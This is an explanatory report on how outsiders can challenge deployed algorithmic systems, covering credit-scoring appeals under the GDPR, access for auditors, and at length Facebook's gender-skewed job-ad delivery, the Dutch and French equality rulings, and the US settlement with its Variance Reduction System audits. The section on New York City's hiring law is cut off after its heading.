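# How outsiders can challenge deployed AI systems and get them reviewed against ethics standards

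## What an outside challenge to an AI system consists of

An external challenge to an AI system is a claim, by someone outside the organisations that build and run it, that the system breaks a stated standard of fairness, safety or honesty. Such claims concern systems already used on the public, for instance in hiring, lending, policing benefits or chatbot conversations. The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it on other people. These are often different companies, so a challenger may have to work out which one should respond.

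In an invented case, Ana, a nurse with a steady salary and no missed payments, applies online for a €5,000 loan, and the bank refuses her within seconds. A colleague on the same pay, who lives across the river, got the same loan a week earlier. Ana suspects that the scoring system, which the bank bought from a software firm, gives lower scores to applicants from her district, where most residents come from immigrant families. She may be right, but she has only two cases to compare and can't inspect the system. As far as she knows, the bank doesn't have to give her anything more than a form letter.

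### From suspicion to remedy

An outside challenge must go through four stages. An outsider who suspects a problem raises the challenge, someone checks the system, the finding goes to a body with the duty or power to act on it, and that body gives an answer that somebody can enforce.

The first stage depends on whether the challenger has standing, the right to bring a claim before a particular body. Ana normally has standing to challenge her own refusal. A civil-rights group or a university researcher whom the bank never turned down may not, even with far better evidence. Either can still write to the bank or to a newspaper, but nobody has to reply. Even before this stage, people must know that an algorithm was involved. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys how audits work in other industries and what AI policy could learn from them. It notes that organisations rarely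 disclose their use of algorithms clearly, and that people who notice harm often lack the vocabulary to report it.

To show a pattern, a checker needs either many of the system's past decisions or permission to send it test cases, and the bank controls both.

A finding then needs a recipient. The responsible body may be a regulator, a court, a certifier, an equality body (a public institution that examines complaints of discrimination) or the developer itself, to which an outsider can send a flaw report. The deciding question is who has a duty to take the finding in. Even that duty may not stretch to acting on it. In Germany, several people wanted a data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA, a company that supplies credit information to banks. The commissioner refused, and they had to challenge the refusal in an administrative court, as the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation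 (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) recounts. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union; the GDPR is the EU's main data protection law.)

The last part of a challenge is the answer, including who must reply, by when, and under what penalty. A challenger can win a ruling and still struggle to get an answer, as an Austrian case shows. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she went to the data protection authority. In a final ruling, an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". She then needed a second court to enforce the ruling. That court did not know what the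 firm had to hand over in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which answered in February 2025. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain which of her data it used and how, in a form that lets her understand and challenge the decision, and sending her the algorithm is not enough.

### What "be fair" has to become

Ana also needs a standard that she can say the bank failed to meet. Ethics standards come in four kinds. Principles are general commitments to things like fairness or transparency. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the research group AlgorithmWatch had listed more than 160 documents of this kind by 2020. Technical standards, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, set out procedures or measurements, and a company can usually ignore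 them unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. Legal duties bind everyone they cover. A company's own promises are voluntary, but the company can hardly object to being judged by them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that codes of ethics are a weak safeguard because they are abstract and nobody reliably enforces them, but that they are still useful as criteria "that a developer concedes are appropriate for evaluating its behavior".

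Suppose the bank has promised on its website to be fair, and 100 people apply from each side of the river. Of these, 80 west-siders and 50 of Ana's fellow east-siders would repay a loan, and the scoring system approves exactly those 130 people. The system is perfectly fair if fairness means that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but it fails if fairness means equal approval rates, because the east side's rate is only 0.625 of the west side's. (This figure is called the impact ratio, and it is also used in New York City's law on hiring tools, discussed later.) The bank could equalize the rates by approving 65 people from each side, but the system would then fail under the first definition. Fifteen west-siders who would have repaid would be refused, and 15 east-siders who would not repay would get loans.

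Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, call the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness a fundamentally political question. More data will not settle it, and they think an audit can at most aim for a resolution that someone can defend in public. If no one else intervenes, the company will make the choice. Morley and colleagues warn that developers may pick whichever tool uses the most convenient reading of a principle. They do not conclude that principles are useless, and compare them to a country's constitution, which people don't fault for giving no direct help in regulating medical appliances.

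One solution is to take the criterion from existing law. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against discrimination in housing, rather than whether it is biased. Ana could similarly ask whether, between January and June, the bank's approval rate for east-siders was more than two percentage points lower than for west-siders with the same income and repayment history. That question specifies a population, a period, a measure and a pass mark. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, and the bank's lawyer would object to it, but both sides would know what claim they were disputing.

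Brundage and colleagues call a statement in this form a verifiable claim, meaning a falsifiable statement for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely it is to be true. One of their examples is an AI developer's promise to follow data usage protocols it has already specified, which anyone who can see the protocols and the logs can check. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which someone would have to break down much further before it could be checked. For breaking down such claims, they point to a method from aviation and nuclear safety in which the company states a claim, lays out the evidence, and spells out the argument meant to connect the two. An outsider can then challenge the claim, the evidence, or the argument. If the bank claims equal treatment and its evidence is that the model never receives an applicant's ethnic origin, Ana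 can accept the evidence but challenge the argument, because a postcode can stand in for origin.

### Who audits, and what they can see

An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. A company may run one itself (an internal audit) or hire someone to do it (a commissioned audit). A journalist or a researcher may also do one without asking the company (an uninvited audit).

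The standard labels of first-, second- and third-party audit are less helpful. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call a consultant paid by the company a third party, while the uninvited work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this definition includes employees of the same company who work on other teams, though it is clearly meant to describe outside professionals. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who pays, who set the questions and who decides on publication.

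Whoever does the audit, its reach depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into types, of which these bear most on Ana's case:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show about Ana's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | The system's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Whether two applications that differ only in address get different answers |
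| Records and data ("outside-the-box") | Training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment, results of internal tests | Approval rates on each side of the river, and whether the developer had already noticed a gap |
| The full system ("white-box") | The model's internal parameters and calculations, with freedom to modify it | How the model arrives at a score, including through stand-ins for address |

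Black-box access, which shows an auditor only a system's outputs, can mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the flaw. White-box access is also incomplete, because it typically excludes the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and suits AI particularly well, since an auditor can query a model repeatedly.

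The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, but both assume an auditor who can query the system at will, which Ana cannot do. She can query her bank's system only by applying for a loan, and submitting a hundred fictitious applications could get her into legal trouble. In a dispute like hers, the bank's records would probably be more useful than the model's parameters because they show what happened to real applicants.

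Internal auditors can in principle see everything, but their employer can punish them for what they find or stop them from publishing it. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to the company's product plans. Commissioned auditors see only what their contract allows. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA, the audit covered only the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

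Uninvited auditors have the least access to a system, but they have produced some of the best-known findings. The US standards agency NIST had tested face recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. An outside study, Gender Shades, prompted it to start. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

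Access is just as scarce for the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as an ordinary user. Developers who granted more typically did so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, with auditors at higher levels relying less on the company's own claims. According to the paper, no one currently has the technical and organisational means to reach the top two.

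### The case for letting outsiders in

Raji and colleagues base their argument on auditing in other industries, where quality suffers if the company picks and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool than when the firm under inspection paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Raji and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

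Independent auditors need access to the systems they examine, and Raji and colleagues call the lack of it the most significant vulnerability of current AI auditing. Auditors also need legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how its algorithm delivers advertisements, Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Raji and colleagues want professional standards that would limit auditors' legal liability and remove the credentials of anyone who sells a company's information or mishandles its data. They would open the role to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, and put summaries of all audit results in a register so that companies could not hide bad ones.

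It is uncertain how far evidence from fields such as emissions testing applies to algorithms. The paper acknowledges that its selection of studies is incomplete and that the ingredients may work only in combination, so access might achieve nothing without independence. Some of the findings are also mixed. In finance, for example, forcing companies to rotate their auditors has shown only modest benefits.

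Companies have reasons to resist outside review, and some are good. Brundage and colleagues accepted in 2020 that developers have justifiable worries about commercial secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but objected to the use of those worries to evade scrutiny. Auditors can examine a system without the company giving it away. NIST tests companies' face recognition models through a custom interface, which Raji and colleagues cite as a way to protect proprietary information during an audit. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy it, and others in which they work inside a secure room. The EU's judges took a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case. They ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must hand the material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the interests,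 and that a national rule that automatically denies the customer access is unlawful.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules that followed the Enron scandal. Raji and colleagues cite this figure even though it weakens their own case, and they grant that a broad "ethics audit" could be expensive for a young firm. Answering a narrow question like Ana's would cost much less, but somebody still has to pay for it, and if the company does, the problem of independence returns.

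Outside auditors also need context. Understanding the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform might take an auditor a long time, and one who stays long enough to learn it may become too friendly with the company to report problems. Kim and colleagues think a proper assessment has to cover how an organisation built and governs a system as well as the system's outputs, and their method involves interviewing people from executives to end-users. An uninvited auditor cannot do that, but can establish that something is wrong, which is often enough to make a regulator ask for the remaining information. Nobody in this debate proposes abolishing internal audits, and Raji and colleagues say only that the public cannot rely on them alone.

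### One decision or the whole system

If Ana wants her €5,000 loan, she can appeal the bank's decision, using her own file as evidence. Getting the bank to stop marking down her district would mean challenging the system, which requires evidence about many applicants. A successful appeal may leave the scoring unchanged for the next applicant from the east side, and a challenge that forces the bank to rebuild its scoring may still not get Ana her loan.

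The appeal is the easier of the two to bring, and it has just become easier in the EU. New consumer credit rules took effect on 20 November 2026 in Austria (Handelsverband, *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026) and Germany (Verbraucherzentrale NRW, *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*). Where a lender's check on a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower has a right to human intervention, according to the European Parliament's summary. Under the directive's text, as reproduced by the legal database Lawplayer, this includes a clear explanation of the assessment and the logic behind it, a chance for the borrower to give her own view, and a review on request. These rights do not oblige the lender to review anyone else's assessment.

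An appeal can still produce evidence for a wider challenge. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the CJEU suggested that a company might tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the bank has to tell Ana that a west-side address would have got her the loan, she has the first solid evidence about the system, which an equality body or a journalist could build on.

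Each of the seven cases that follow, from Facebook's job advertisements to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, had to have a public record to be included. Challenges that companies or regulators ignored are less likely to leave one, so they are under-represented, and the success rate among these seven is a poor guide to the chances of the next person who complains. People who never complain are also missing, and they are not a random sample. Raji and colleagues cite research on American city hotlines in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems in their streets. Studies of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator conflict. Early data suggested the opposite, but later work found a similar bias.

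## Facebook's job advertisements: one algorithm, two routes to a remedy

Facebook shows men and women different job advertisements, even when the employer has asked it to show a vacancy to everyone. Global Witness, a British campaign group, measured the difference by buying ads itself. It and women's rights groups then took the results to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. Both bodies ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, discriminates by sex, but neither could compel Meta to do anything. In the United States, the federal government had already sued Meta over housing ads and made it rebuild part of its delivery system. The American court could compel Meta to act, but the case covered only housing.

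### How a neutral advertisement gets a male audience

An employer who buys a job ad on Facebook sets a budget and targets an audience, such as all adults within 30 miles of Leeds. The budget rarely covers the whole audience, so Meta chooses who in it sees the ad, a step called delivery. An employer can target men and women equally and still have the ad shown disproportionately to one sex.

Meta chooses the viewers by auction. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, all the ads aimed at that user compete for the slot, and the one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

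Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Meta also places the bids on the employer's behalf, so the employer normally controls none of the three numbers.

Suppose a garage in Leeds advertises for a mechanic, and Meta bids £1 for each click. Meta predicts a 3% chance that Tom will click and a 2% chance that Sara will. Adding a quality score of 0.01 makes the ad worth 0.04 in Tom's auction and 0.03 in Sara's. If a running-shoe ad is worth 0.035 in both, Tom sees the job and Sara sees the shoes. If the same numbers hold for most men and women in Leeds, nearly everyone who sees the vacancy will be a man, even though Meta predicts that women are two-thirds as likely as men to click. Because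 Sara never sees the job ad, she cannot click on it and show that the prediction was wrong.

The same result can occur even when the predictions are identical. Suppose Meta gives Tom and Sara the same 3%, but the shoe company pays more to reach women, so its ad is worth 0.05 in Sara's auction. Sara again doesn't see the job ad, this time because of another advertiser's higher bid. Someone who sees only the final audience can't tell which of the two explanations is correct.

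### Global Witness's test

Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to run them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. It did not choose an audience by sex, and let Facebook's standard delivery setting decide who saw the ads. About a week later it checked who had seen them, using the audience breakdown that Facebook gives advertisers, so it needed no special access. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

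In the UK, men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for a nursery nurse ad and 77% for a psychologist ad. The group later ran tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa and reported similar biases, according to a CNN story carried by the broadcaster KVIA. In the Dutch complaint, the figures were 97% women for receptionists and 96% men for mechanics, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm.

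The make-up of Facebook's user base cannot explain these numbers. If the site had more men than women, both the mechanic ad and the nursery nurse ad would have been shown to more men than women.

But Global Witness could not see the predictions or the auctions, so it could not say how much users' past clicks, rival advertisers and Meta's modelling each contributed to the skew. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". That may well be true on average, and the test can't refute it. A handful of ads is also weak evidence of how common such skews are across all the vacancies on the site.

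Academic auditors have tried to rule out some of these explanations. Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first paired-ad audits, in 2019. In such an audit, researchers run two ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and compare who sees each. If other advertisers outbid them for women's attention, this affects both ads alike, so it can't by itself explain why one ad reaches a larger share of men than the other. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so auditors use public voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location reveals their race. These audits have found skews by both sex and race. Later auditors concluded that the skews in job and education ads may break US anti-discrimination law.

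A paired audit still picks up the effect of users' own behaviour. If women click less than men on ads for mechanics, the audit will find a skew, and a court or an equality body has to decide whether the difference in clicks excuses it.

Global Witness also tested targeting by submitting job ads that excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved them after asking the group to confirm that it was complying with the non-discrimination policy. Global Witness withdrew the ads before anyone saw them. At the time, Facebook prevented advertisers from targeting job ads by age or gender only in the US and Canada.

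### How the burden of proof moved to Meta

Global Witness first took its UK findings to the country's equality and data protection regulators. In June 2023, Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes used Global Witness's Dutch and French results in four more complaints, one to the equality body and one to the data protection authority in each country.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann jointly filed the petition with the Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which is independent and state-funded. It helped that organisations could file it, since a woman who never sees a job advertisement is unlikely to know she has grounds to complain.

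They alleged indirect discrimination, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts people of one sex, ethnicity or other protected group at a particular disadvantage. Unlike most direct discrimination, it can be lawful if the company shows an objective justification. Someone who brings such a claim in Europe only has to establish facts that make discrimination plausible. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate.

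That rule made up for the test's main weakness, which was that Global Witness could not rule out rival advertisers as the cause of the skew. Meta had the auction records and could have checked. According to *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, a MediaLaws commentary on the ruling, the test results created a presumption of discrimination that Meta could not rebut. Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the suggestion that this could promote stereotyping. Bannor says Meta told the hearing that the system also uses age, interests and location.

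On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads* (2025), Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this, and must now revise it. Somewhat surprisingly, the Institute treated the discrimination as indirect even though sex was among the inputs. The US government, in its own case against Meta, alleged both direct and indirect discrimination.

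Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. This did not stop the Institute from ruling.

The Institute found no age discrimination, although the complainants' tests had shown ads reaching some age groups more than others. Bannor reported the finding without giving the Institute's reasons. Evidently, proof of an uneven audience is not always enough to win, even when the company bears the burden of proof.

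France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures brought the case, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur found that Facebook's system indirectly discriminates by treating users differently because of their gender. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, and gave them three months to act.

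### Rulings that nobody has to obey

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Dutch Institute's decisions are only advisory, though they look much like court judgments. When the Institute told Meta that it "must" revise the algorithm, it was stating what the law requires, but it could not enforce this. The French measures were also recommendations.

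Meta rejected the French decision on 4 November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The three-month deadline passed in January 2026. Neither Meta nor the complainants appear to have announced any change to how Facebook delivers job ads in Europe. In her interview nine months after the French deadline, Bannor praised the Dutch ruling as a precedent and mentioned no change in the product. She thinks the ruling was the first time a big technology company had to answer under a European country's equal treatment law.

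By 2023, Meta had extended its limits on targeting job, housing and credit ads to more than 40 European countries and territories, including the Netherlands and France, and it said that advertisers could no longer target these ads by gender. Global Witness had asked for this after its UK test, but Facebook said at the time that it was already considering it, so it is hard to say how much credit the group deserves. The change came before both rulings and did not affect how ads are delivered, so although a garage can no longer exclude women from seeing its job ad, they may still be excluded through Meta's auctions.

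An equality body's advice can be more useful to a company that wants it. In 2023, the Dutch dating app Breeze, which had about 30,000 active users a month, asked the Institute to review its matching algorithm. Some users had said in a survey that they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity among their suggested matches. Breeze then checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. This matters more on Breeze than on most dating apps, because users see only a handful of profiles a day and can't keep swiping for more.

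Breeze asked whether the law allowed it to adjust the algorithm, and the Institute answered that it had to. The discrimination was indirect. The algorithm had no access to users' photos or ethnicity data, but popular profiles got more exposure, and most users were light-skinned people who, Breeze assumed, tended to prefer their own ethnicity. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute told it to remove the effect. This would not count as positive discrimination, the Institute added, because it would only bring dark-skinned users closer to equal treatment.

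The evidence against Breeze was weaker than the evidence against Meta. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that neither Breeze nor the Institute cited research for the assumption about users' preferences, although studies of online dating do support it. No outsider tested Breeze's system either. But Breeze did not dispute the claim. It already wanted to fix the problem and sought legal backing to do so, which an advisory opinion could provide. An advisory opinion against Meta achieved much less because Meta wanted to win the case.

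### The American settlement

Complaints about discriminatory ads on Facebook had been building in the US since 2016, according to Reuters (2022). In 2019, the company settled several lawsuits by civil rights groups and stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. Outside researchers then audited its tools for finding similar audiences and found that the demographic bias remained.

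The US housing department, HUD, opened a complaint on its own initiative, so the case did not depend on a house-hunter proving that she had missed an ad. HUD investigated and charged Facebook with discrimination. The company chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD referred the matter to the Justice Department.

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three allegations. The first is that Meta let advertisers choose audiences by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. The second is that its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, relied partly on such characteristics. The third, that Meta's delivery algorithm also relied partly on them, concerns the same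 kind of conduct as the European complaints about job ads.

Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054. This was the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed, though negligible for a company of Meta's size. The other terms were more demanding. Meta had until the end of 2022 to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and build a system to reduce the skew in their delivery. If the department found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. A judge approved the terms, which gave the court authority to settle disputes over what information Meta had to disclose.

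### How Meta measures and corrects the skew

Meta responded with the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did and changes the bids when the two groups diverge.

The process starts when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. Meta also checks for ads that should have the label and refuses to run them without it. Meta then works out the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the ad's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights people in proportion to how many ads they saw, so frequent users count more. It measures a sample of up to about 6,000 people from this audience.

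Once the ad is running, Meta counts its impressions (the times it appears on someone's screen) for each group. It takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not ask for their race, so it estimates this from surname and postcode using US census data. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions. Suppose men account for 55% of the eligible audience for the Leeds garage's ad, if VRS applied there, and women for 45%. After 1,000 impressions, 960 have gone to men and 40 to women:

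Variance = ½ × (|0.55 − 0.96| + |0.45 − 0.04|) = ½ × (0.41 + 0.41) = 0.41

410 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience. The settlement is looser and allows a variance of 10%, which this ad would meet once men's share fell to 65%. Men and women would still be treated unequally at that point, because the impact ratio, the measure in New York City's hiring law, would be only about 0.66.

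To reduce the variance, a machine-learning module raises or lowers the ad's bids. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to the target. It does not receive an individual user's sex or race. In the example, it would tend to bid more for people like Sara and less for people like Tom. Meta repeats the measurement while the ad runs. The advertiser learns nothing about the adjustments or their effect on the price.

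No single ad has to meet the limit. Meta and the department agreed on coverage, the share of housing ads in each four-month period whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For sex, with the 10% limit and ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage had to reach 80.6% by April, 84.8% by August and 90.2% by December. The final targets then applied until the settlement expired. The results below are for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

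| Measure | Ads with at least 300 impressions: target | Result | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

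Meta beat every target, most of them by several points. But the targets for race were lower, and almost one housing ad in five could exceed the 10% limit for race without putting Meta in breach.

### The reviewer, and the end of oversight

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consultancy, as the settlement's outside reviewer, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. This is better than a company picking its own auditor unsupervised, though Meta still pays the firm. The settlement determined what Guidehouse had to check, and the department published the firm's reports, so Meta could not hide a bad result.

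Meta gave Guidehouse only the total impressions by group for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from those totals. Its figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse had no access to records of individual users or impressions and did not run test ads of its own, so the match confirms Meta's calculations but not the totals behind them.

Guidehouse tested parts of the process on invented data for 10 million users and 10,000 ads. Meta's sampling introduced no bias by sex or race, but the results depended on how sure Meta had to be of someone's race before assigning them to a group. Meta requires a probability of 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable. In the real data, Guidehouse found that some samples were too small and some impressions were missing from the calculation. As a worst case, it counted every affected ad as a failure. Coverage for race at the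 10% limit then fell from 83.8% to 83.0% among ads with at least 300 impressions, still above the 80.1% target.

The Justice Department announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, from January 2023, that Meta would have to provide any information needed to verify compliance and that the court would decide any disputes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's November 2025 copy of the docket, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, has no entry after January 2023, so the court does not seem to have had any disputes to decide.

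Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the U.S. Department of Justice appears to have announced an extension, a final assessment or a decision about what would happen to VRS afterwards. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Several more should have followed, but they may be missing only because the department last updated the page in January 2025. A month before the deadline, *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on skewed ad delivery, still described VRS as operating on housing, credit and job ads. If Meta has kept VRS running past the deadline, it is probably doing so by choice.

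### An evaluation that Meta did not commission

Imana and colleagues tested what VRS does to real ads using only the access of an ordinary advertiser. They ran each ad twice and labeled one copy as housing, which switches VRS on. They could not use actual housing ads, because leaving the label off one copy would break Meta's rules. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Meta does not seem to object when advertisers label such ads as housing.

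Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, split equally between Black and white men and women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, tested separately for race and sex and run three times each, made 36 pairs. The two copies in each pair went to different, randomly chosen audiences so that they would not bid against each other, but this meant they may have faced different competitors.

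VRS reduced the skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without VRS, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS.

These results look slightly better than they should. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with VRS on. Because this estimate served as the benchmark, those same ads were bound to come out fairly close to it. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes VRS works as intended, and they saw no way to get a better one from outside the company. Still, the audience that saw the ads did shift, whatever the right benchmark is.

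The most relevant test for job ads was much smaller. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. The researchers ran the hair-product ad, which they expected to go mainly to Black women, under each label with three different audiences. Under the housing label, its audience was 43–44% Black. Under the employment and credit labels, it was 55–60% Black, not far from the 60–65% without VRS, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing.

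The test covered one ad for one product and measured race, whereas the European cases were about sex, so it would be rash to conclude that VRS does nothing for job ads in general. But Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job ads. Imana and colleagues recommend that it publish the targets it does use, so that others can check what the voluntary extension does.

### What the targets leave out

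Across the 36 pairs, ads with VRS on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Equality came partly from showing the ad to fewer people, which does not help people looking for housing.

The settlement permits this because its targets are based on impressions, not on how many people an ad reaches. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half male and half female, the ad's variance is zero.

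The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. They allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. Among nearly 33,000 political ads the researchers examined on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, so exempting those ads would exempt most impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta chooses its largest ads for exemption, but they recommend that the outside reviewer check by comparing the spending and impressions of the ads that pass with those of the ads that fail.

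Splitting the budget by group may be a cheaper way to get a balanced audience. The researchers divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons, this generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The researchers do not present it as a finished solution, and an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions. Employers couldn't easily do this themselves, because Meta no longer lets advertisers target job ads by gender. Meta would have to split the budget for them, as it already does for other purposes.

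### What each route changed in the product

The American case led Meta to withdraw an audience tool for housing advertisers and build a correction into Facebook's ad auctions. Outside researchers could detect the effect of that correction with $20 ads. The European cases established that Facebook's delivery of job ads breaks equality law in two countries, but Meta does not seem to have changed the delivery in response. It introduced its European targeting limits before either ruling.

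The difference came from the Justice Department's power to take Meta to trial if the new system fell short. A trial could have forced the company to disclose far more about its algorithm than it wanted to. The Dutch Institute and the Défenseur des droits could not make a comparable threat. Better evidence does not explain the difference, since Global Witness's figures for job ads were as striking as anything in the American record, and Meta failed to answer them when it had the burden of proof. The American penalty of $115,054 does not explain it either, because it was too small to frighten the company.

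Neither route did much for the people who were not shown a job ad. The American penalty went to the government, and the reported outcomes in the Netherlands and France include no compensation. Compensation would also be hard to arrange, because nobody knows which women would otherwise have seen the ad for the mechanic's job, or which of them would have applied.

The American remedy could partly be copied in Europe. Meta's method of estimating race requires US census data, but VRS takes users' sex from their own profiles, which European users also have. Meta already has a way to measure and reduce the kind of skew that the Dutch and French bodies objected to, but no one with the power to order its use for European job ads has yet done so.

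## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

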